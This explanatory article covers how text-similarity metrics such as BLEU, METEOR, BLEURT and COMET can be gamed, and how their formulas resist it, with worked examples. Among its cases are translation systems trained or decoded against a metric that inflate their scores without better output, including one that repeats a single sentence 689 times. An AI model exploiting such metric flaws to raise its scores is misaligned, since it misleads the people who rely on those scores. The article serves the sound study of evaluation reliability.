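# How automatic text-similarity metrics can be gamed, and which design features resist it

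## What does a text-similarity metric measure, and what counts as gaming it?

A text-similarity metric is a formula or program that scores a machine-generated text (the candidate) by how closely it resembles a text that a person wrote for the same purpose (the reference). Researchers use such metrics mainly to judge the quality of machine translations, summaries and image captions. The two best-known metrics are BLEU, which IBM researchers devised for translation in 2001, and ROUGE, its counterpart for summaries. By 2010, according to *NLG Evaluation* (2026), Reiter's short history of how generated language is evaluated, researchers expected every translation paper to report BLEU and every summarisation paper to report ROUGE.

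The alternative to an automatic metric is human judgment, which is slow. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest in which human judges rate competing systems. In 2025, the judges for English into Italian made 7,740 assessments at about 100 seconds each, which is more than 200 hours for a single language pair (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). A team that changes its system every day cannot wait that long, whereas BLEU takes seconds and always gives the same text the same score.

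Software cannot simply mark a translation or summary right or wrong, because a sentence has many good translations and a document has many good summaries. Metrics instead measure how closely the output resembles one or a few references. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of evaluation practice, point out that a handful of references cannot cover everything a good system might write, and that the comparison becomes less trustworthy as the task becomes more open-ended.

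### Precision, recall and the main metrics

Most of the older metrics count n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. Precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate. Take the reference "The committee rejected the plan on Monday", which has seven words and six two-word runs, and three possible candidates:

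| Candidate | Word precision | Word recall | Two-word precision | Two-word recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee rejected the plan | 5/5 | 5/7 | 4/4 | 4/6 |
| The committee approved the plan on Monday | 6/7 | 6/7 | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| On Monday the panel turned down the proposal | 4/8 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 1/6 |

The first candidate has perfect precision but loses recall because it leaves out the day. The second reverses the meaning but still scores well on all four measures. The third is a fair paraphrase but scores lowest on all four. These scores measure shared wording, which often, but not always, goes along with shared meaning.

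The main overlap metrics, which apply a fixed formula to such counts, are these:

- BLEU combines the precision of runs of one to four words with a brevity penalty, a factor that lowers the score of output shorter than the references.
- ROUGE is a family of scores for summaries, built originally around recall.
- METEOR also matches synonyms and words with the same stem.
- CIDEr compares an image caption with several captions that people wrote for the same picture.
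- chrF counts runs of characters instead of words.

Learned metrics compute the score with a neural network:

- BERTScore turns the words of both texts into vectors with a language model and matches the vectors, so that "rejected" and "turned down" can count as close.
- BLEURT, after training on human ratings, predicts a rating from the candidate and the reference.
- COMET does the same for translation and takes the source sentence as a further input.
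- MetricX, from Google, predicts how bad a translation's errors are, so a low score is good.

Some versions of COMET and MetricX need no reference at all and work from the source text alone, which researchers call quality estimation.

Even a perfect similarity metric would not directly measure a text's quality or usefulness. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Belz and Gatt, which found that how human-like a system's text is may be unrelated to how well people perform a task with it. Human reference texts are also no longer always better than the machine output compared with them. In the 2025 WMT contest, human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. Reiter concludes that if a candidate may be better than the human text, its distance from that text is a poor guide to its quality.

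Overlap metrics are still used partly because many individual errors average out. A corpus-level score pools the counts over a whole test set, while a sentence-level score, like those in the table above, uses only one sentence. Reiter reviewed BLEU in 2018 and, according to a summary by Gehrmann and colleagues, found it useful as a diagnostic tool while developing translation systems, but advised against using it for other tasks or for single segments of text.

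### Three uses of a score

Researchers can report a metric's scores in a paper once the system is finished. Developers can also use the metric while building the system, by adjusting settings until the score peaks, filtering the training data with it, or training the model directly to raise it. They can also use a metric to choose the output, by having the system generate many candidates for each sentence and keep the one that scores best. No reference exists at that point, so a common method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, compares the candidates with one another and keeps the one that a chosen metric rates as most similar to the rest.

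Optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a system searches for high-scoring outputs, is lowest when a metric only scores finished outputs for a results table, because the score cannot change them. A team that tries ten versions and publishes the best has made one choice among ten. By contrast, the translation system in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) generated 20 candidates for every sentence. Over a test set of 1,000 sentences, that means 1,000 separate choices among 20, and each choice can exploit a quirk in how the metric scores that sentence.

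Selection of this kind is still limited to what the model already writes, whereas training can change what it writes. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used minimum risk training, in which the model produces a dozen candidates for a training sentence, the metric scores them, and the training step makes the high scorers more probable. The altered model then produces the next dozen candidates. Over many rounds, the model can drift to sentences that it would practically never have written at the start.

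Pombal and colleagues use the term "metric interference" for cases where a metric has helped to shape the output it scores. An ordinary evaluation computes M(x, h(x), r), where M is the metric, x the source text, h(x) the system's output and r the reference. Under interference, the expression becomes M(x, h(x; M), r), because the output also depends on M.

### What counts as gaming

Gaming a metric means raising its score without the improvement that the score is meant to show, whether or not anyone intends to. It has happened if the score rises while independent human ratings of the texts do not. Ratings are independent if the judges don't see the scores and the ratings weren't used to build the metric or the system being scored. The concern dates back to at least 2014, when *CIDEr*, the paper that introduced the captioning metric of that name, discussed the metric's "gameability".

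Some cases are hard to classify as gaming or real improvement. People generally rate the output of minimum Bayes risk decoding above ordinary output, so its higher score can reflect a real gain but exaggerate it. In one experiment by Pombal and colleagues, using COMET to select outputs raised the COMET score by more than one point. Between two ordinary systems, a gap of that size would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues think this figure is probably too high when COMET has selected the outputs. A reader cannot tell from the score alone whether the output improved modestly or not at all.

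A metric can be gamed in three ways. The first is to deliberately write bad text that scores well. Such text proves that the formula has a loophole, but it is little evidence of whether a working system would ever produce text like it by accident.

An optimiser can also exploit a flaw in a metric without anyone intending it to. When Yan and colleagues trained an English–German system to maximise BLEURT, the BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero and the translations became obviously worse. The system produced the same clumsy German sentence, praising a hotel's location and staff, 689 times in a test set of about 3,000. That sentence scores 0.87 on BLEURT against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you".

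Accidental gaming by developers is harder to spot because the text looks fine. Pombal and colleagues trained small English–Chinese systems, each on 80,000 sentence pairs selected from a pool of 10 million using a different quality-estimation metric. Every system ranked first on the metric used to select its data. Filtering also beat a random sample on most metrics, so some of the gain was probably real. But a developer looking for the best filter would get three different answers, depending on the metric.

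In the 2025 WMT translation contest, automatic metrics and human judges disagreed about which system was best. The organisers released automatic rankings in August, and Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that these might favour systems that re-rank their candidate translations with a metric. One entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, led the automatic rankings in all but one language pair. Human judges later placed it considerably below the best systems, though it was still the strongest entry in the contest's restricted category. This is weaker evidence than a before-and-after comparison of one system, because it cannot show how much of the entry's score did not reflect translation quality.

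### Why correlation with human ratings is not enough

The usual evidence for a metric is a correlation study. Researchers collect outputs from several systems, ask people to rate them, and compute how closely the metric's ordering matches the human one. For example, *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found that MetricX and COMET agreed best with the human raters, while BLEU was close to random for translation from Spanish into Esperanto. WMT's yearly competition between metrics, including WMT (2026), also ranks entries by their correlation with human scores.

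That is good evidence for using the metric in a results table, but not for training on it, because training leads to outputs that the study didn't include.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the point a precise form. They study reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, and in which the reward is often only a proxy for what the designers want. They define a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true goal over the behaviour of a base policy, roughly the system as it was before optimisation. For text, their definition amounts to

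$$r = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{base}}\left[\frac{M(y)-\mu_M}{\sigma_M}\cdot\frac{Q(y)-\mu_Q}{\sigma_Q}\right]$$

where y is an output of the base system, M(y) its metric score and Q(y) its quality in the eyes of human judges. The μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of each over the same outputs. The average weights each output by how often the base system produces it. An output that almost never occurs therefore adds almost nothing to r, unless its score is wrong by an enormous amount.

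Suppose that once in a million outputs, a base system writes a worthless sentence that scores highly. A study with 1,000 rated outputs has about a one in a thousand chance of including it, so the study can accurately report a high correlation between the metric and the ratings. Picking the best of 20 candidates will rarely find the sentence either. Training on the metric might find it, because whenever the model writes something that resembles the bad sentence, the high score makes similar outputs more likely.

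Laidlaw and colleagues observed the same breakdown in four realistic settings. In a traffic simulator, higher average speed correlated with shorter commutes as long as the cars drove like typical human drivers. When the researchers optimised for speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the base policy.

Correlation is still useful. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that optimising a proxy with a penalty for moving away from the base policy guarantees a minimum improvement in the true goal, and that a stronger correlation allows a smaller penalty. Developers can therefore do some optimisation against a well-correlated metric, provided the system's outputs stay close to those on which people checked the metric. Complete immunity to gaming is unrealistic, though. Laidlaw and colleagues cite earlier work by Skalse and others, which found that a proxy is unhackable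 only if it equals the true goal up to scaling.

A text metric can become misleading even when it is only used to choose among a small number of candidates. Pombal and colleagues first compared a large translation model with a smaller one, neither of which used a metric to choose its output. For more than 70% of sentences, COMET and chrF scores moved in the same direction. The team then compared the small model's output with and without COMET choosing among 20 candidates. For about a third of sentences, COMET rose while chrF fell. Freer wording could explain a drop in chrF, but a similar distortion appeared when the team compared COMET with human scores from the 2024 WMT contest, which is harder to attribute to wording.

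### How widely researchers still use overlap metrics

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers published at four conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics, and 81.5% of the translation papers reported BLEU. COMET has been the second most common metric in translation since 2022, but papers that use it typically still report BLEU, a habit that Yang and colleagues call "metric inertia". Surveys of narrower fields found similar patterns. *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025) found ROUGE in 74 of 113 studies and BLEU in 60, and *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Generative Language Modelling for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found BLEU in 61% of papers.

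Researchers usually don't explain why they chose a metric. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues manually reviewed 110 papers from 2023 for *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) and found no stated reason for 77% of the metric uses.

Human evaluation, the other half of the test for gaming, is getting rarer. Yang and colleagues found that it fell to 43% of papers in 2025, while 46% used a large language model to grade the text. Only 26% of translation papers over the whole period included any human evaluation. The WMT contest, however, is moving towards more of it. In 2025 its organisers used automatic scores to decide which systems the human judges would see, but for the next round WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every entry except obviously bad outliers.

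## How is a BLEU score computed?

BLEU multiplies an average of its four n-gram precisions by the brevity penalty. Most parts of the formula are meant to block an easy way of inflating the score.

In *Bleu*, a 2001 IBM research report, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues modelled the metric on word error rate, which speech recognition researchers already used to compare a transcript with a correct one. They adapted it to allow for several references and for legitimate differences in wording and word order. The name is short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", because the metric was meant to stand in for human judges.

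### Clipped precision

Plain word precision is easy to game. Papineni and colleagues use the example of a candidate that reads "the the the the the the the", with the references "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat". All seven of the candidate's words occur in a reference, so its precision is 7/7.

Clipping removes the reward for repetition. For each word, BLEU takes the largest number of times it occurs in any single reference and gives the candidate credit for no more than that. "The" occurs twice in the first reference and once in the second, so the limit is two and the precision falls to 2/7. The same rule applies to longer runs. For runs of n words, the clipped precision over a whole test set is

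$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{C}\sum_{g \in C}\min\big(\text{count}_C(g),\, m_C(g)\big)}{\sum_{C}\sum_{g \in C}\text{count}_C(g)}$$

where C is a candidate sentence, g is one of the distinct n-grams in it, count_C(g) is how often g occurs in that sentence, and m_C(g) is the most times g occurs in any one of the sentence's references.

### Runs of up to four words

Word precision ignores order, even with clipping. Reversing the reference "the committee approved the budget late on Friday" gives "Friday on late budget the approved committee the". All eight words still match, but none of the seven two-word runs does. Counting longer runs therefore prevents a system from scoring well by listing the right words in any order.

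Two-word runs also help separate good translations from bad ones in real examples. The IBM report includes this poor translation of a Chinese sentence: "It is to insure the troops forever hearing the activity guidebook that party direct". Its word precision was 8/14, but only one of its 13 two-word runs occurred in a reference. A good translation of the same sentence scored 17/18 for words and 10/17 for two-word runs.

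Papineni and colleagues stopped at runs of four words because that gave the best correlation with their English-speaking judges, though stopping at three or five worked about as well. A follow-up on French and Spanish, *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002), found that single words best predicted the judges' ratings of adequacy, meaning how much of the content a translation conveys. Longer runs better predicted fluency.

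### Why BLEU pools its counts

BLEU is a corpus-level score, so the program pools the clipped counts instead of averaging sentence scores. Suppose a system produces a 5-word sentence with 5 matching words and a 45-word sentence with 18. The average of the two precisions is 0.70, but the pooled precision is 23/50, or 0.46, because the long sentence counts for more.

A single sentence is too small a sample for this kind of counting. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues noted in *BLEU*, the 2002 conference version of the report, that a system that writes the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" loses heavily on longer word sequences if every reference happens to read "economy of East Asia". They expected such accidents to cancel out when researchers compare systems over a whole test set, provided the references come from several translators with different styles. That argument is reasonable for accidents,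 but it doesn't cover a system that exploits the same quirk in sentence after sentence, because those errors all shift the score in the same direction.

Pooling also means that one broken sentence can lower the score a lot. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, took the output of a strong Japanese–English system and replaced the last sentence with a single token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7 because the repeated tokens counted toward the denominator for the entire test set. (Papers usually multiply the score by 100, so 25.5 means 0.255.) If BLEU were an average of sentence scores, one bad sentence in a thousand could lower it by at most 0.1 points. Replacing the same sentence with a blank line left the score at 25.5.

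### Why BLEU uses a geometric mean

Precision falls steeply as the runs of words get longer. In an English–German example from the documentation of SacreBLEU, the standard program for computing BLEU, the precisions are 54.4%, 26.6%, 14.9% and 8.7%, each very roughly half the one before. Single words would dominate an ordinary average, so BLEU takes the geometric mean, the fourth root of the product of the four precisions, which here is 20.8%.

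With a geometric mean, equal percentage changes have equal effects. If this system raised its one-word precision by a tenth, from 54.4% to 59.8%, its score would go from 20.8 to 21.3. Raising the four-word precision by a tenth, from 8.7% to 9.6%, would have the same effect. With an ordinary average, the one-word improvement would raise the score about six times as much as the four-word improvement.

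Multiplication also means that one zero makes the whole score zero. This helps against gaming. The reversed sentence about the committee has precisions of 8/8, 0/7, 0/6 and 0/5, so an ordinary average would give it 0.25, but BLEU gives it 0. A sentence that isn't trying to game the metric can also score zero. "The committee passed the budget on Friday" does, because it has no three-word run in common with the reference. Papineni and colleagues thought this would be extremely rare in a test set of reasonable size, and pooling makes it rare. For single sentences, software usually avoids zeros by adding a small amount to the counts, which is called smoothing.

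It is less clear whether the geometric mean agrees better with human judges. Papineni and colleagues found that it did slightly better than their best arithmetic average. In *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2002), Doddington objected that low counts of long n-grams could add noise to the score. His variant for NIST, the US standards agency, used an arithmetic average. It also gave rarer n-grams more weight, partly to make gaming harder, since common phrases are the easiest to match by luck.

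*BLEU Deconstructed* (Song, Cohn and Specia, 2013) later compared the two averages on systems from the 2008 WMT contest. The arithmetic version had an average correlation with human rankings of 0.801, against 0.796 for standard BLEU, a difference too small to settle much. The geometric mean gives scrambled text a zero, and that is probably a better reason to prefer it than the small difference in correlation is to prefer the arithmetic mean.

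### The brevity penalty and the missing recall term

Precision alone favours very short output. The IBM report gives the example of a candidate translation, "of the", for a sentence whose references are at least 16 words long. Both words and the two-word phrase occur in a reference, so the single-word precision is 2/2 and the two-word precision is 1/1. A system could score well on precision by translating only the fragments it could translate with high confidence.

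Papineni and colleagues did not add recall, the obvious remedy, because they wanted to use several references at once, and a good translation uses only one of the possible wordings. Their example has three references, "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do". The candidate "I always invariably perpetually do" covers all five distinct reference words, while the good translation "I always do" covers only three. Recall over the pooled references would therefore reward piling up synonyms. The researchers considered aligning the references to identify synonyms, but thought this too complicated.

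That reason has weakened. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) point out in *Tangled up in BLEU* that researchers have recently used BLEU with only one reference, although its inventors designed it for several. With one reference there are no alternative wordings to pile up, but the formula hasn't changed.

In place of recall, BLEU has the brevity penalty:

$$BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

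Here c is the total length of the candidate translations and r is the total length of the references. If a sentence has several references, only the one closest in length to the candidate counts toward r, so a 12-word candidate with references of 12, 15 and 17 words is treated as the right length. Output that is 10% too short overall loses about 10.5% of its score, and output half the right length loses 63%.

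BLEU has no separate penalty for long output, because extra words already lower the precision. The brevity penalty is applied to the test set as a whole. Papineni and colleagues chose this because a sentence-by-sentence penalty would heavily penalize small deviations in short sentences, but it leaves a system some freedom over where to be brief. Doddington wrote that the penalty was meant to help prevent gaming. In their follow-up, Papineni and colleagues called it "recall on length", which is a fair description because it checks that the candidate has enough words, but not that they cover the content of the reference.

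Putting the parts together gives the standard formula:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

### A worked example

The candidate "the committee approved the budget on Friday" leaves out one word of the same reference, "the committee approved the budget late on Friday".

| Run length | Runs in the candidate that the reference lacks | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | none | 7/7 |
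| 2 words | "budget on" | 5/6 |
| 3 words | "the budget on", "budget on Friday" | 3/5 |
| 4 words | "approved the budget on", "the budget on Friday" | 2/4 |

The word "the" occurs twice in each sentence, so clipping changes nothing. The four precisions multiply to 0.25, and the fourth root of that is 0.707. The candidate has seven words and the reference eight, so the brevity penalty is exp(1 − 8/7) = 0.867. The score is 0.707 × 0.867 = 0.613. Leaving out "late" lowers the score both by breaking up the longer runs and by making the sentence shorter.

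Suppose a system repeats a high-confidence phrase until it reaches the right length, as in "the committee approved the the committee approved the". Without clipping, its precisions would be 8/8, 6/7, 4/6 and 2/5. With no brevity penalty, it would score 0.691, higher than the honest translation's 0.613. Clipping lowers the precisions to 4/8, 3/7, 2/6 and 1/5 and the score to 0.346. Papineni and colleagues were referring to this trick when they wrote in their follow-up that clipping "counters against cheating". This repetition is a more serious threat than seven copies of "the", which would get a BLEU score of zero even without clipping because no reference contains "the the".

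Clipping may matter less for real translation systems. Song and colleagues tuned a German–English system on BLEU with clipping and again without it, then asked people to rank the translations. The judges preferred the system tuned with clipping in 29% of comparisons and the one tuned without it in 28%. The researchers had expected the unclipped score to encourage too many common words such as "the", and suggested that the longer runs of words had prevented this. But the test had only 143 usable rankings from one language pair, and the tuning only adjusted the weights of a few components, such as the translation probabilities and the language model. An optimiser that can change every word of the output could exploit repetition far more easily.

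In the same study, the brevity penalty mattered more than clipping. Song and colleagues measured how well each version of the formula ordered pairs of translated sentences, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order as the human ranking minus the share in the opposite order. Standard BLEU, with smoothing, scored 0.212. Removing clipping lowered the score to 0.210, while removing the brevity penalty lowered it to 0.188. Replacing both precision and the penalty with recall raised it to 0.239, as one might expect with only one reference. However, when Song and colleagues ranked whole systems instead of sentences, the recall versions they tried did slightly worse than BLEU on average.

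### How the IBM researchers checked it

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on English translations of about 500 Chinese sentences from 40 news stories. Three commercial translation programs and two people each translated the sentences. One of the people was a native speaker of neither language, and the other was a native English speaker. The table gives the five BLEU scores, measured against two professional reference translations.

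| Translator | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Program 1 | 0.0527 |
| Program 2 | 0.0829 |
| Program 3 | 0.0930 |
| Human, native in neither language | 0.1934 |
| Human, native English speaker | 0.2571 |

To see whether these differences could be due to chance, the researchers split the test set into 20 blocks of 25 sentences and scored each block separately. Even the small gap between programs 2 and 3 was statistically significant.

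Ten native Chinese speakers living in the United States and ten native English speakers then rated the translations of 50 of the sentences from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The English speakers judged only how readable and fluent the English was. BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers.

A correlation over five points is weak evidence, even when it is high. Mathur and colleagues showed that a few outliers can inflate such correlations. In the 2019 WMT contest, BLEU's correlation with human scores for English–Kazakh was 0.85 over 11 systems, but 0.58 after they removed two outliers. Similarly, the IBM test compared two people with three programs that scored far lower, and almost any sensible metric would have ranked the people higher.

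BLEU's gap between programs 1 and 2 was about three times its gap between programs 2 and 3. The English speakers' ratings had almost the same proportions, with gaps of 0.326 and 0.114 points, though this comparison covers only three programs. The Chinese speakers found no reliable difference between the two human translators, although BLEU scored one of them a third higher than the other. Papineni and colleagues suspected that these bilingual judges had cared more about content than about fluent English.

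In follow-up experiments, Papineni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 for Arabic, again with five "systems" of which two were people, and high correlations for French and Spanish. The US defence research agency DARPA had NIST build a scoring tool based on BLEU. When Doddington tested the metric there, it clearly separated professional translators from machines, but its scores matched the judges' rankings of the professionals much less closely. He suggested that the differences between professionals were too subtle for n-gram counts to detect. This hardly mattered for judging machines in 2002, but it matters more now that machine output often competes with human translation, as the 2025 WMT results showed.

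None of these experiments could test whether BLEU resists gaming, because the metric was new and the commercial programs and human translators in the IBM study had no chance to adapt to it.

In the validation, the better human translator scored only 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four, so a BLEU score is not a percentage of correctness. A translation gets a perfect score only if it is practically a copy of a reference, and extra references raise the score by giving the translation more to match. Papineni and colleagues warned against even rough comparisons between test sets with different numbers of references.

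### How tokenisation changes the score

Before counting n-grams, a program has to decide what counts as a word, a step called tokenisation. If a full stop stays attached to the last word, "Friday." does not match "Friday". If the program splits it off, nearly every sentence gains an easy match, because most candidates and references end in a full stop. The original BLEU only converted the text to lower case. NIST's tool also separated most punctuation from words and kept numbers whole.

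Choices like these can change the score as much as a real improvement would. Marie and colleagues processed the reference and one system's Chinese–English output from the 2020 WMT contest in several common ways, without changing the translation itself.

| Processing | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None beyond the scoring tool's own | 36.6 |
| Lower case | 38.2 |
| Standardised punctuation | 37.8 |
| Tokenised with the Moses translation toolkit | 37.1 |
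| Tokenised, with standardised punctuation | 38.5 |
| The same, with more aggressive splitting | 39.5 |

A team that reported a BLEU score of 39.5 next to a rival's 36.6 would appear to have made a large advance. By the previous section's definition, this counts as gaming even if the team used the script it had always used.

In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) found that scores on 2017 WMT data differed by up to 1.8 points between common configurations, and by about one point on average. Readers cannot correct for these differences with a fixed adjustment, because their direction varies. For one system, switching from Moses tokenisation to the official WMT script raised the German–English score from 31.2 to 33.0 but lowered the English–Russian score from 33.3 to 32.0.

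Some mistakes inflate the score further. Older systems often replaced rare words with a marker for "unknown word". If a researcher accidentally does this to the reference too, the markers in the output match those in the reference. Post simulated this for English–Finnish, and the score rose from 22.2 to 25.4. He thought some published papers might contain the error but had no direct evidence. An early version of his own research pipeline had also altered the reference, which changed his scores by half a point.

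Papers often don't give enough detail for readers to spot such problems. Post could not work out how four of seven influential papers had computed BLEU. One of the four was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Even the name of a test set could be ambiguous, because the 2014 WMT English–German set exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences.

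Post's solution was SacreBLEU, a program that takes the system's output as ordinary text and does the tokenisation itself. For standard test sets it also downloads the references, so users don't need to handle them. It prints each score with a short signature that records the number of references, the treatment of capitals, the tokeniser, the smoothing method and the software version. Two scores on the same test set are comparable if their signatures match.

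Researchers were slow to adopt SacreBLEU. Marie and colleagues reviewed 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that nearly 40% of those from the last two years compared their results with scores copied from other papers. Not all of these papers used SacreBLEU, and some compared a SacreBLEU score with one from another tool, which defeats its purpose of making scores comparable. The program is still in active use, and piwheels' *sacrebleu* page lists a release from January 2026.

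SacreBLEU, a standard tool, makes scores comparable, but its default settings don't suit every kind of text. The default tokeniser relies on spaces, which Japanese doesn't put between words. In an example from the tool's documentation, a Japanese translation scores 2.1 with the default tokeniser and 14.5 with one made for Japanese.

Tokenisation can also inflate the score. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example with glosses, written labels for signs such as "HAMBURG1*" and "STADT2*". The default tokeniser splits off each asterisk as a separate word. The candidate and reference share no run of more than two signs, but after the split they share two runs of four "words", largely made up of asterisks, and the score rises from 10.18 to 25.61.

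## What can raise a BLEU score without making the text better?

BLEU counts every word that differs from the reference as the same kind of error, whether or not it changes the meaning. The table gives BLEU scores for five candidates against the reference "The committee approved the budget late on Friday". None is shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty does not apply.

| Candidate | Precision for runs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 words | BLEU |
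|---|---|---|
| The committee approved the budget late on Monday | 7/8, 6/7, 5/6, 4/5 | 0.841 |
| The committee rejected the budget late on Friday | 7/8, 5/7, 3/6, 2/5 | 0.595 |
| The committee passed the budget late on Friday | 7/8, 5/7, 3/6, 2/5 | 0.595 |
| The committee approved a budget late on Friday | 7/8, 5/7, 3/6, 1/5 | 0.500 |
| On Friday evening the panel passed the spending plan | 4/9, 1/8, 0/7, 0/6 | 0 |

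The candidates with "rejected" and "passed" both score 0.595, although "rejected" reverses the meaning and "passed" preserves it, because BLEU credits only identical words. An unrelated word such as "painted" would score the same. The last candidate is a fair paraphrase but scores zero because it shares no run of three words with the reference. The honest translation in the previous section, which left out only "late", scored 0.613, so BLEU penalizes reversing the committee's decision about as much as dropping one adverb.

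Writing "a budget" for "the budget" lowers the score even more than reversing the decision. BLEU gives all words equal weight, so an error's effect on the score depends on how many runs the word belongs to. The second "the" belongs to four of the reference's five four-word runs, "approved" to three and "Friday" to only one, so getting the day wrong lowers the score least.

Common words also dominate the score over a whole test set because there are so many of them. In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) took human-written captions from the COCO image collection, treated one caption per picture as a system's output, and scored it against the other four. They then replaced certain words with a marker for "unknown word". Replacing every "people" lowered BLEU from 19.95 to 19.53. Replacing every "a", which made up 16.7% of the words,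 lowered it to 9.20. Replacing the same share of words, chosen at random from content words such as nouns and verbs, lowered it only to 13.63. Changing every "woman" to "man" lowered it by about a third of a point.

A system can raise its BLEU score more by getting articles such as "a" and "the" right than by naming the right objects. One remedy is to give rare n-grams more weight, as the captioning metric CIDEr does.

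### Reordering the matched phrases

BLEU checks word order only within runs of up to four words. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) shows how much reordering this allows. If a candidate is cut wherever two neighbouring words do not form a pair that occurs in a reference, every matching run lies inside one of the pieces. Shuffling the pieces therefore cannot break a match, and it may create a new one by chance.

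The candidate with "rejected" has three pieces: "the committee", "rejected" and "the budget late on Friday". These can be arranged in six orders. One of them, "The budget late on Friday rejected the committee", also scores 0.595.

In general, a candidate of k words contains k − 1 two-word runs. If b of them match, there are k − 1 − b places to cut, which makes k − b pieces and

$$(k-b)!$$

possible orders. Callison-Burch and colleagues applied this to a machine translation of a sentence about a prisoner's flight to Miami. It had 18 words and punctuation marks and 10 matching pairs, so it had eight pieces and 8! = 40,320 orders. For one of the systems in a 2005 evaluation by NIST, some sentences had more than 10⁷³.

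A system can also replace any word that matches no reference with another non-matching word without changing its score. Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that replacing "when" and "taken", the unmatched words in the Miami sentence, with "black" and "helicopters" would leave its score the same. Extra references help account for legitimate differences in wording, but they also let a candidate combine phrases from several references. One nonsensical candidate built this way contains both "would take" and "carry him", two translations of the same verb, and scores the same as the original output.

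From these counts, Callison-Burch and colleagues infer that people are unlikely to find all the tied candidates equally good, so BLEU can stay level while quality falls, or rise without real improvement. The inference is sound, but it is about possible texts and doesn't establish how often a system would write one of them. Translation systems of the time included a language model, a component that favours word sequences common in ordinary text, which would have made them unlikely to produce most of the scrambled orders.

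The number of possible orders also shrinks as a translation gets closer to the reference, and an exact copy is a single piece with only one order. At ordinary scores, the number is still very large. In the SacreBLEU example in the previous section, 26.6% of the two-word runs matched. At about that rate, a 20-word sentence has five matching pairs out of 19, which leaves 15 pieces that can be arranged in about 1.3 trillion orders.

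### METEOR's answer

*METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) addresses both exact matching and word order. It pairs each word of the candidate with at most one word of the reference, matching identical words first, then words with the same stem, and then synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. If there are several references, METEOR scores the candidate against each one separately and keeps the highest score, so mixing phrases from different references does not raise the score.

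The score starts from the precision P and recall R of the paired words, with most of the weight on recall:

$$F_{mean} = \frac{10PR}{R+9P}$$

Single words carry no information about order, so METEOR then subtracts a penalty for matches scattered over many chunks. A chunk is a run of paired words that stand next to each other, in the same order, in both texts. The program groups the matches into as few chunks as possible and computes

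$$\text{Penalty} = 0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matched words}}\right)^3, \qquad \text{Score} = F_{mean}\,(1-\text{Penalty})$$

Banerjee and Lavie give the example of the candidate "the president spoke to the audience" and the reference "the president then spoke to the audience". All six of the candidate's words match, in two chunks, so the penalty is 0.5 × (2/6)³, or about 0.02. The penalty reaches its maximum of 0.5 if no two matched words are neighbours in both texts.

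On the committee example, METEOR improves on BLEU by matching synonyms. If its synonym list pairs "passed" with "approved", the sentence with "passed" has eight matches in one chunk and scores 0.999. But the sentence with "rejected" still has seven matches in two chunks and scores 0.865, because METEOR doesn't account for how much the unmatched word changes the meaning.

METEOR's synonym list can also be exploited, because METEOR accepts two words as synonyms if they share any sense, whatever the context. "Works" and "plant" can both mean a factory, so "she watered the works" could match "she watered the plant" perfectly.

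METEOR's chunk penalty only partly deals with scrambled text. The committee reference written backwards has eight matches in eight chunks and scores 0.5, whereas BLEU gives it zero. The penalty also depends on the number of chunks, whatever their order. With the reference "She sold the house in March", the good sentence "In March she sold the house" and the scrambled "House in March she sold the" both have two chunks and score 0.981. The permutations that Callison-Burch and colleagues described move whole matched phrases, so they generally leave the number of chunks unchanged too, although a repeated word such as "the" can alter how METEOR pairs the words. Callison-Burch and colleagues warned that METEOR might share BLEU's weakness to some degree.

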